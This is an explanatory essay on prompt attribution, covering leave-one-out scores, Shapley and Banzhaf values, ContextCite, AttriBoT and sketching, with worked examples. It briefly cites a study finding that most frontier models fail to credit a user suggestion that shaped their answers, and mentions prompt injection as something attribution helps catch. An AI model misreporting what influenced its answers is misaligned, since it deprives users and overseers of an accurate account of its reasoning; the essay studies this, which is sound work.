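# Interpretability as Knowing Which Parts of a Prompt Caused a Language Model's Response

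## What it means to ask which parts of a prompt caused a response

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and generates text in reply, called the response. The prompt may include instructions, a question, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the outputs of software tools such as a web search. Prompt attribution is the attempt to work out which parts of the prompt caused the response. On one definition of interpretability, being able to do this is a large part of what makes a model interpretable.

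Knowing which parts of a prompt caused a response has practical uses. A lawyer who gets a one-line answer from a two-hundred-page case file will want to see the page that led to it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, mention two other uses: improving the material in a prompt after learning which parts had an effect, and catching prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will process.

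### How a prompt becomes a response

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model takes the whole sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the response reaches a length limit.

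Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the step as a formula. Let C stand for the supplied documents, Q for the question, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the tokens of the response. Then token number i is

rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where "~" means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". The probability of a whole response R is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

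p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × …

Suppose the response is "3 pm", and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.96 and then gives "pm" a probability of 0.99 once "3" is in place. The probability of the whole response is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.95. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even when each token is likely, so researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. For "3 pm" it is about −0.05. The closer the log-probability is to zero, the more likely the response is given the prompt.

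A prompt determines the probability of each possible response, and the actual response is sampled at random from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses on different runs, so a researcher who changes the prompt and gets new text can't tell from that alone whether the change or the sampling caused the difference. Measuring how much the change shifts the probability of the original response avoids much of this problem. Tracing causes is also harder because the model's output becomes part of its input. When the model generates the tenth sentence of a response, its input includes the previous nine, and a line in the prompt may affect the tenth sentence only through its effect on the second.

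### Interpretability as understanding causes

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves the field's research ill-posed. The paper also cites the opposite attitude, from Kevin Murphy's 2023 machine learning textbook, which holds that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist.

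The causal definition of interpretability leads to the question of which parts of a prompt caused a response. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have found out about explanation, defines interpretability as how well an observer can understand what caused a decision, where a decision is any output of an AI system. Miller credits the definition to a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton, but the emphasis on causes is probably Miller's own. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, quotes Biran and Cotton as calling a system interpretable if people can understand its operations, with no mention of causes, and describes Miller's version as an adaptation. Barbiero and colleagues report the two definitions in the same way.

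Miller also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is a good one, and it need not describe the process that produced the decision. Language models will write a justification for almost anything on request, so asking a model what its answer depended on is unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions that came with a suggested answer from the user. When the suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of the eleven models credited it only 1–31% of the time. After a model was trained to acknowledge such influences in its reasoning, the reasoning separated influential from uninfluential suggestions with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final answers still did so at 0.50, which is chance. Users can't identify the influence by inspection either, because an answer can agree with their suggestion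 without depending on it.

Other definitions set different goals. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) defines interpretation much more broadly, as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships in the data or relationships the model has learned. Using a language model to find a pattern in a table of medical records is interpretation in this sense, even if it doesn't explain any particular response. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where models' training data comes from, defines interpretability as the extent to which people can directly understand a model's internals.

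The closest alternative to the causal definition defines interpretability by prediction. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo proposed in 2016 that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Barbiero and colleagues formalize this by requiring that a user who reasons from the inputs, translated into terms she understands, reach the same result as the model. They regard Miller's definition as close to this one, with causes added. Causes matter because a user can predict a response without knowing what produced it. A person who knows from her own diary that a meeting is at 3 pm can predict that a competent model will answer "3 pm" and still not know which of two emails in the prompt the answer came from. She would discover this gap in her understanding only when someone edited one of the emails.

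*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas by making the prediction about an intervention. An attribution must predict the effect of a change, such as masking a token, before anyone runs the test. If Δℓ is the observed change in the output's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution implies, then the attribution must satisfy |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The variables that receive credit must also be part of the computation that produced the output, and the change must be of a kind that the model's training supports.

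*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) divides interpretability into behavioural, which studies a system's inputs and outputs, and mechanistic, which studies its internal mechanisms. Prompt attribution is mostly behavioural. A researcher changes the input and observes the output without examining the network's internals, which helps when a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights private. The causal definition also allows researchers to study the internals, and some think that is the only way to settle what a prompt did.

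### Treating a prompt as an experiment

The same definition applies to prompts. The possible causes are segments of the prompt, and the effect is the response. Segments can be words, sentences, paragraphs or whole documents, depending on how detailed an answer someone wants. The experiment is an ablation, which means running the model again with one or more segments deleted, masked or replaced.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues number the segments, usually sentences, from 1 to d. They describe each version of the prompt by a list v of d ones and zeros, with a zero for every deleted segment. Then f(v) is the probability that the model, given that version, would generate the original response. An attribution method gives each segment a score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score only the supplied documents, a task they call context attribution, but the same set-up extends to instructions, earlier turns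 and anything else in the prompt.

Compared with causal questions about the world, this is a comfortable position. An epidemiologist who wants to know whether a chemical caused an illness cannot assign people to decades of exposure, and nobody lives the same life twice. People who met the chemical may also differ from people who did not in a dozen other ways. None of this troubles an experimenter with a prompt. She can set every input at will, restore the original exactly, and repeat the run a thousand times on an identical copy of the model. Miller remarks that attributing causes is in many cases the easiest part of explaining an AI system, because the causes are formalised and the underlying model gives access to them. (He thinks the harder part comes afterwards, since a list of causes is not yet something a layperson can use.)

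The main practical limit is computation. One worked example in *ContextCite* has a context of 98 sentences, which can be kept or deleted in 2⁹⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10²⁹. Any method can therefore run only a tiny sample of the possible experiments.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each of which needs stronger evidence than the level below it. For prompts they look like this:

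- **Association.** In a log of past conversations, do prompts containing the word "urgent" tend to get shorter responses?
- **Intervention.** If someone adds "urgent" to prompts, do the responses get shorter on average?
- **Counterfactual.** This prompt contained "urgent" and got a short response. Would that response have been longer without the word?

Prompts containing "urgent" might get shorter responses even if the word doesn't cause them. For example, people in a hurry may write "urgent" and also ask simple questions, which could account for the short responses. Adding the word to prompts while changing nothing else tests whether the word itself has an effect. But even if it shortens most responses, it may have had no effect on a particular one. "Which parts of the prompt caused this response?" is a "why" question, which Miller places at the counterfactual level.

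Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often make claims at one level on evidence from a lower one. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) whether the model will refuse, that is an association. It shows that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it computes refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is an intervention, but it does not show that this is the only mechanism or that the effect will hold against new attacks. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which an attack succeeded.

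To see how common the mismatch is, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They compared the causal level each paper's procedure could establish with the level its wording implied, and found that roughly half the claims could read as stronger than their evidence. In a typical case, researchers intervene on a component and then write that it "encodes" something. The figure is uncertain because it depends on how the annotators assigned ordinary verbs to causal levels, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap more to a young field's vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The figure also doesn't cover claims about prompts.

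Prompt attribution can reach the counterfactual level more easily than work on internals can. If the software always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, the model is a fixed function of its prompt, so deleting a sentence and rerunning shows what the model would have generated without it. It is still easy to overclaim, because a few such tests on one prompt provide little evidence about other prompts. Joshi and colleagues also warn against treating a sufficient cause as a necessary one. This applies to prompts too, since a sentence may be enough to produce an answer by itself even though the model would have given the same answer without it.

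### Causing a statement and supporting it

Researchers have used "attribution" to mean two different things. One group looked for sources that support a model's statement, as a citation does, and the other looked for sources that caused the model to make it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

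A source that corroborates a statement would do so whether this model, another model or a person made it, but whether the source contributed to the statement depends entirely on the model. Worledge and colleagues applied the idea of contribution only to training data, where the comparison is with a model trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to the prompt, where the comparison only requires running the same model again.

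When a model misreads a document, a sentence can contribute to the answer without corroborating it. Suppose a clinic's leaflet contains the sentence "The clinic is closed on Mondays in August". A user pastes in the leaflet and asks about Mondays in May, and the model answers that the clinic is closed. A search for corroboration finds nothing, because no sentence in the leaflet supports the answer. A search for contribution finds the sentence about August, because without it the model would have had no reason to answer "closed". The user can then read that sentence and spot the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give misreadings of this kind as a reason to study contribution separately.

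Part of a prompt can also support a response without causing it. Worledge and colleagues use the example of asking for the Moon's diameter, which is 3,475 kilometres. An encyclopedia article in the prompt would fully corroborate that answer, but it may have contributed nothing if the model would have produced the figure from its training anyway.

### Why "contributed" still needs a definition

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define attribution scores as measures of a segment's "importance" to the response. Under their working definition, removing an important segment should change the response substantially. Two years later, Trinh and colleagues still found the word ambiguous because it can refer to the segment's text or to the knowledge the text carries. They give the example of software documentation stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the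 model learned the same fact in training, deleting the passage may change nothing, so the text made no difference even though the answer depends on the fact it states.

Trinh and colleagues want a good method to give such a passage a high score. They also judge a segment's importance by whether it helps the model reach the correct answer, so they disagree with Cohen-Wang and colleagues about the clinic leaflet. The sentence about August caused an error, so an attribution method should find it by the standard in *ContextCite*, but it doesn't count as important under a standard based on correct answers.

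Asking what caused a response also requires defining what counts as a different response. In their discussion of training data, Worledge and colleagues suggest that a source contributed to the answer "3,475 kilometers" if the model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would answer "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing. A method that measures only the probability of the original wording could count both answers as changes.

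Philosophers have disagreed about causation for much longer, and Miller's survey sorts their theories into two families. In dependence theories, a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, or would have been less likely. In transference theories, a cause passes something physical, such as energy, to the thing it affects. Accounts of contribution in language model research divide in roughly the same way. Three resemble dependence theories and define a segment's contribution as the effect of removing it, its average effect over many combinations of segments, or its membership in a set that is necessary or sufficient for the response. The fourth is closer to a transference theory and concerns how the network uses the segment internally.

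### Two small examples

Two invented examples illustrate the differences. In both, a user asks an assistant "When does the meeting start?" and the response is "3 pm". The prompt contains three notes, A, B and C. Note C is about parking and has no effect on the response.

In the repeated-fact case, note A reads "The meeting starts at 3 pm" and note B reads "Reminder: meeting at 3 pm". Either note alone is enough for the answer. In the two-part case, note A reads "The meeting starts one hour after lunch ends" and note B reads "Lunch ends at 2 pm", so the answer depends on both notes.

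The probability of "3 pm" is 0.95 when the prompt contains enough information and 0.05 when it does not. The 0.05 allows for a lucky guess, since 3 pm is a common meeting time. The higher probability is 0.95 rather than 1 to allow for other responses, such as "15:00".

| Notes in the prompt | Probability of "3 pm", repeated-fact case | Probability of "3 pm", two-part case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
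| A only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each row holds whether or not note C is present, so the table covers all eight combinations of the three notes. Real models give less tidy numbers, but the two patterns are familiar. The social psychologist Harold Kelley, whose work Miller reviews, distinguished events with multiple sufficient causes from events with multiple necessary causes. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, makes a similar distinction. It labels an answer "either" when each of two inputs alone reproduces the answer the model gives with both, and "both" when neither does so alone.

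The two cases differ only in the middle rows, where one note is present and the other is missing. Someone who compared only the full prompt with a prompt lacking both notes would see the same rise from 0.05 to 0.95 in each case, and could not tell a repeated fact from a two-part one. Further deletions cannot add anything to the table, so if two difference-making accounts disagree about how much note A contributed, they disagree about what "contributed" means, not about how the model behaves.

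## The view that a part contributes if the response changes when it is removed

On the simplest account of contribution, a segment of a prompt contributed to a model's response if removing it would have changed the response, and didn't contribute otherwise. Philosophers call this a difference-making account of causation, and lawyers have long used a version of it.

### The but-for test in law and philosophy

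English and American courts usually decide whether a defendant caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both tort and criminal law, and attributes its appeal to a concern with whether the act made a difference to what happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test in words that could almost describe an ablation, as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

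One event can have several but-for causes. The Court's example was a collision that happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. A but-for cause can also be small. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Court gave the example of a man weakened by several diseases who dies after someone poisons him. The poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would have survived the diseases without it.

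*Burrage* also shows that the test can be hard to apply to people. Joshua Banka died after taking heroin along with several other drugs, and the man who sold him the heroin faced a 20-year minimum sentence if the death resulted from that drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that contributing was not enough and reversed the judgment against the seller. Someone studying a language model can settle the equivalent question by running the model again without the segment.

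David Lewis based a philosophical theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in his theory, an event e causally depends on an event c if e would not have happened without c. Lewis later extended the definition to events that happen by chance, so that e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. Suppose a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks, and someone turns a dial that lowers the number required. If the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause even though the bomb might have exploded anyway, because the explosion would otherwise have been very unlikely. The extended definition suits language models because their responses are sampled randomly. In the two-part case, note A can be a cause of "3 pm" even though the model had a 5% chance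 of giving that time without it.

The account also appeals to people who write prompts, because removing a sentence is one of the edits they could make. The interpretability company Leap gives an example from PIZZA, its open-source attribution tool, which removes or replaces pieces of a prompt and measures how much the output changes. Leap gave GPT-3.5 a prompt in which Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils" and John then enters the room. The prompt ended with a question about what John thinks is in the box and the instruction "Answer in 1 word". The model answered incorrectly. PIZZA gave "1" and "word" scores of 0.27 and 0.31, compared with 0.09 for each token of "pencils". Leap changed the instruction and got a better answer. One example is weak evidence that such scores help in general, but a user could act on these immediately.

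### The leave-one-out score

To turn the idea into a number, researchers measure how much the probability of the original response falls when they delete a segment. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of segment i as

sᵢ = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without segment i)

where R is the original response. They apply it to the supplied documents and keep the question in place, but the formula works for any segment. The procedure is:

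1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the response.
2. Split the prompt, or the part of it under study, into segments.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under the full prompt.
4. Delete segment i, give the model the shortened prompt followed by the saved response, and add up the log-probabilities of the same tokens again.
5. Subtract the second total from the first, put segment i back, and go on to the next segment.

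The model doesn't write anything new in step 4, so random sampling adds no noise to the score. The score is positive if the segment made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means the response was about ten times as likely with the segment as without it.

The scores below for the two meeting examples are differences in plain probability, which makes them easier to follow. In both examples, the model gives "3 pm" a probability of 0.95 with the full prompt.

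| What is removed | Repeated-fact case: probability left | Score | Two-part case: probability left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Note B | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Note C (parking) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Notes A and B together | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The last row gives the combined effect of the two notes. It removes both at once, so it is not a leave-one-out score. On the logarithmic scale, each 0.90 becomes log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and each 0 stays 0.

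### Hidden backups and scores that are not shares

In the repeated-fact case, notes A and B both state the time of the meeting. Each scores 0, the same as the note about parking, because when one is removed the other still supplies the time. Removing both cuts the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.05, so it would be wrong to take the scores of 0 to mean that nothing in the notes caused the answer.

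The two-part case has the opposite problem. Notes A and B score 0.90 each, which makes 1.80, twice the effect of removing both. The scores therefore can't be shares of the credit. If a company wanted to pay the writers of the two notes according to their contributions, it would have 0.90 to divide between them and no guidance from these scores on how to divide it. (Shapley values, which average a segment's effect over many combinations of segments, do add up to the total.)

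A defender of leave-one-out can reply that both results correctly answer the question "what if only this were removed?" Deleting note A from the repeated-fact prompt does leave the answer intact, and deleting either note from the two-part prompt does spoil it. Answering that question doesn't require dividing the response into shares. The driver who ran the red light and the driver who failed to signal each made the whole difference between a collision and none, and nobody expects their contributions to add up to one collision.

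I think the reply succeeds on shares and only partly succeeds on backups.

If a segment scores 0, a user can delete it alone without changing the response, but deleting every segment that scored 0 could change it. Recomputing the scores after each deletion partly solves this problem, though it takes more runs. For example, once the user deletes note A, note B scores 0.90, which shows that it was a backup for note A, while the parking note still scores 0. Testing every pair in advance would take many more runs, since a document of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, and it would still miss a fact stated three times.

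Courts don't accept the leave-one-out result when the duplicated causes are culpable acts. If two defendants each did something that would have been enough to cause the harm, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts universally hold both liable, even though the harm depended on neither act alone. The Court in *Burrage* did not address this special rule because there was no evidence that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Lewis set such cases aside because people have no clear judgement about them, which makes them poor tests of a theory. Setting them aside is harder to accept for prompts, because the user still wants to know which notes the answer came from.

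Lewis thought that simple dependence missed some causes. In one of his cases, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds back after seeing the first pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's aiming, since the second would otherwise have fired. Lewis therefore defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. Here, the bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's aiming, and the death depends on the bullet's flight because the second assassin has already held back by then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Northcott argued in 2021 that such cases don't refute the view that causation is dependence.

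The leave-one-out score measures whether the response depends on a part of the prompt, but it doesn't trace the causal chain from that part to the response. Suppose a model takes the time from note A and would use note B, which gives the same time, only if A were missing. Note A then scores 0, like the first assassin, because removing it doesn't change the response. To find the equivalent of the bullet, a researcher would have to look inside the network.

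### Cutting the cost of the runs

Scoring n segments takes n + 1 runs, one with the full prompt and one for each deletion. Doubling the length of the documents doubles the number of runs and roughly doubles the length of each, so the total computation roughly quadruples. Liu and colleagues reduce this computation in three main ways.

A language model computes intermediate numbers, called keys and values, for each token, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing sentence 50 therefore leaves the keys and values for sentences 1 to 49 unchanged, so the software can cache them from the full run and reuse them. Averaged over all the sentences, this saves about half the computation, which in theory doubles the speed. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, and the scores stay the same apart from small rounding errors.

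**Hierarchical search** first scores whole paragraphs by deleting them, keeps the highest-scoring ones (perhaps two out of ten), and then tests single sentences in a shortened prompt containing only those paragraphs. It relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' separate scores. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia paragraphs.

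That assumption fails in the meeting examples. If notes A and B are in one paragraph, removing the paragraph lowers the probability by 0.90, but the notes' separate scores add up to 0 in the repeated-fact case and 1.80 in the two-part case. The high correlation suggests that such paragraphs had little effect on the HotpotQA results, but a correlation over all paragraphs can stay high even when the sums are far off for a few of them.

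**Smaller proxy models.** A smaller model from the same family can score the large model's response. It only has to compute how likely the response is with and without each segment, so it needn't be able to write the response itself. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. However, a causal claim about the large model then rests on experiments with a different model. Liu and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the proxy chooses the most promising segments and the large model rescores them. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept only its top ten, these included 85% of the segments with unusually high scores in the large model.

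Combining the methods made attribution more than 300 times faster, and in realistic settings about 30 times faster than generating the response. To measure how much accuracy was lost, Liu and colleagues computed exact scores on three question-answering datasets, picked out the segments with unusually high scores, and checked how highly the faster methods ranked them. For a given amount of compute, AttriBoT ranked them better than the alternatives, which included attention weights and ContextCite. Because the test measured agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, it can't show whether leave-one-out is the right thing to measure.

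### Estimating every score from a limited number of runs

AttriBoT's shortcuts have no guaranteed bound on their error. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with such a bound, under an assumption about the model.

Their method begins by making removal a matter of degree. Each token i gets a down-weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the token and 1 removes it. The down-weights act on attention, the step in which the model forms a weighted average of information from different tokens. Token j's share of that average becomes

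(1 − wⱼ) exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − wₖ) exp(aₖ)

where aⱼ is the attention score the model computes for token j. If two tokens have equal attention scores, each has a share of one half. Setting one token's down-weight to 0.5 cuts its share to one third, and setting it to 1 cuts it to zero. At 1, the result is exactly what the model would compute with that token deleted and the others left in their original positions.

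The log-probability of the response is now a smooth function φ(w) of all the down-weights, and Liaw and colleagues expand it as a Taylor series around the full prompt. The first-degree terms describe how fast the log-probability changes as each token begins to fade. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that developers use in training, gives all of them exactly. The higher-degree terms describe how that rate changes as a token fades further and how tokens interact. There are far too many of these to compute one by one, because a 1,000-token prompt has a billion entries at degree three.

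The algorithm estimates the terms it needs by sketching, or taking random combinations of them. It picks a random direction that changes each token's down-weight by a different random amount, then computes how the first-degree terms change along that direction. The result for token i mixes the token's own higher-degree terms with its interactions with every other token. Multiplying by the random amounts for token i and averaging over many directions cancels the interactions and leaves an estimate of the token's own terms. The algorithm then runs exact deletions for the tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

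The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the collection of all degree-r terms and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The function is stable if

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. Taking B = 4, the limit on each degree is a quarter of the limit on the one before, so the algorithm can ignore all but the first few degrees.

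For a stable function, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε runs. That number does not depend on the prompt's length, and it slightly more than doubles when the error is halved. Adapting an earlier sketching method, which Sam Gunn designed for training data, would take on the order of log(n)/ε² runs for n tokens. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that learns about the model only through this kind of run can improve on the first algorithm's number of runs by more than a constant factor, though an algorithm that used the network's structure in some other way might.

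With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 (on a scale where α(4) = 1) with a 1% chance of failure takes roughly 114,000 runs, so the guarantee doesn't reduce the number of runs for a prompt with fewer tokens than that. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, since constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, but each sketching run takes more computation than an ordinary one. Sketching also requires access to the network's internals, while plain deletion works on any model whose owner reports log-probabilities.

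Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. The prompt contained twelve short passages on unrelated subjects and a question about what colour a certain coating turns when heated. Only the seventh passage had the answer, blue. The researchers treated each passage as one segment and ran 128 trials with eight random directions each. The estimated size of the terms fell from degree one to degree four, as stability would imply, and the estimates varied less between trials than those from the adapted version of Gunn's method.

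However, Liaw and colleagues computed the seventh passage's score exactly and kept that passage in the prompt while sketching the rest, so the experiment tested stability and the sketches only on the eleven passages that were irrelevant to the question. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that with twelve segments it may be faster to run every deletion.

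## The view that contribution is an average effect over many combinations of parts

A leave-one-out score measures a segment's effect against a single background, the rest of the prompt unchanged. Note A scores 0 in the repeated-fact case only because that background includes note B. The averaging account defines a segment's contribution as its average effect over many backgrounds, including ones where other segments are missing.

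The background is often accidental. If a search tool had returned one document fewer, note A's leave-one-out score might have been 0.90 instead of 0, with no change to note A or to how the model handles it. An average over many backgrounds depends less on such accidents. It can also divide credit between notes, which a company needs if it wants to pay the writers of notes A and B according to their contributions.

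### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing the winnings of players who cooperate. For a prompt, the players are the segments and the winnings are the rise in the response's probability. We start with no segments and add them one at a time, each in its original place in the text. The Shapley value of segment i is the rise in probability when we add segment i, averaged over every possible order of adding the segments.

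Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give an equivalent formula that runs over sets instead of orders. Let n be the number of segments and v(S) the probability of the original response when only the segments in S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out segment i, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding i to the background S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before i.

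Shapley's rule is the only one with all of these properties:

- The scores add up to the total effect, v(all segments) − v(no segments).
- Two segments that have the same effect on every background get the same score.
- A segment that has no effect on any background gets 0.
- If the measured quantity is the sum of two others, each segment's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

In the meeting examples, note C has no effect on any background and gets 0. That leaves two orders to consider for note A.

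| Order | Effect of adding A, repeated-fact case | Effect of adding A, two-part case |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.90 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Note B gets the same scores. The two notes' scores add up to 0.90 in each case, so the company can use them to pay its writers. But the scores are the same whether either note was enough or the model needed both, so a user can't learn from a Shapley value of 0.45 what deleting note A would do. Leave-one-out scores do differ between the cases. They are 0 when either note was enough and 0.90 when the model needed both.

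### Measuring how two parts interact

One more number separates the cases. The interaction between A and B is the effect of the two notes together minus the effects each has alone:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

For the repeated fact, the interaction is 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90. The two notes together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, because the second adds nothing to the first. For the two-part case, the interaction is 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = +0.90, because neither note has any effect alone. A negative interaction indicates that the parts are redundant, and a positive one indicates that they work jointly.

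In longer prompts, the interaction between two segments can depend on which others are present, and further terms describe interactions among three or more segments. A document of 98 sentences has 152,096 possible triples. Since nobody can run all 2⁹⁸ combinations of sentences, practical methods estimate even the single-segment averages from a sample.

### Fitting a simple formula to random deletions

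ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a simple formula to the results of random deletions. It works as follows:

1. Generate the response and split the supplied documents into sentences.
2. Choose a random version of the documents, as if flipping a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it.
3. Compute the probability p that the model would give the original response, or one chosen statement within it, from this version.
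4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 32 times.
6. Fit the formula b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d to the log-odds, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not.
7. Take the weight wᵢ as sentence i's score.

Using log-odds prevents impossible predictions because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, become log-odds of 2.94 and −2.94. For the plain probabilities in the repeated-fact case, the best formula of this kind is 0.275 + 0.45 for each note present, which predicts a probability of 1.175 when both notes are there.

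Step 6 uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This assumes that few sentences matter, and without some such assumption, 32 runs could not determine 98 weights. The assumption suits the data fairly well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two, and found that statements by Llama-3-8B often had only a handful of relevant sentences. In their worked example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect. Deleting both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a formula without interactions fitted well.

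The meeting examples fit this view less well, because the weights don't distinguish the two cases. When the model is fitted to every combination of notes without a penalty, notes A and B each get a weight of 2.94 in both. The constant b differs, at −1.47 for the repeated fact and −4.42 for the two-part case, but ContextCite returns only the weights.

### How well the scores predict deletions

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA; TyDi QA, which contains questions about whole Wikipedia articles (166 sentences on average); and CNN DailyMail, which contains news articles to summarise. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients (how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in each token's internal representation)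 and the similarity in meaning between a sentence and the response.

One measure, the **top-k log-probability drop**, was how far the log-probability of the statement fell when the researchers deleted the k highest-scoring sentences together, for k = 1, 3 and 5. No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, because leave-one-out finds the single most damaging deletion. At larger k it can do worse than other methods, because it may give a score of 0 to every sentence in a set that matters only as a group.

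The linear datamodeling score tests all the sentences' scores at once. The researchers deleted random sets of sentences, added up the scores of the sentences that remained after each deletion, and checked whether these sums ranked the deletions in the same order as the model's actual probabilities. A perfect match gives a rank correlation of 1.

With 32 runs per response, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives on both measures, and more runs often improved it further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The second measure somewhat favours ContextCite because it uses the same kind of random deletion that ContextCite learns from. Later methods used these results as a baseline. AttriBoT did better than ContextCite on Liu and colleagues' test, which compared methods against exact leave-one-out scores.

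Contribution scores can also omit a lot despite a high linear datamodeling score. In the meeting examples, notes A and B each score 0.45 whether the model needed one note or both, and the rank correlation is 0.82 in either case.

### The choice of weights

The averages that ContextCite estimates are not Shapley values. If the fit had no penalty and covered all combinations equally, each weight would be a Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer who studied power in voting systems in the 1960s:

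βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

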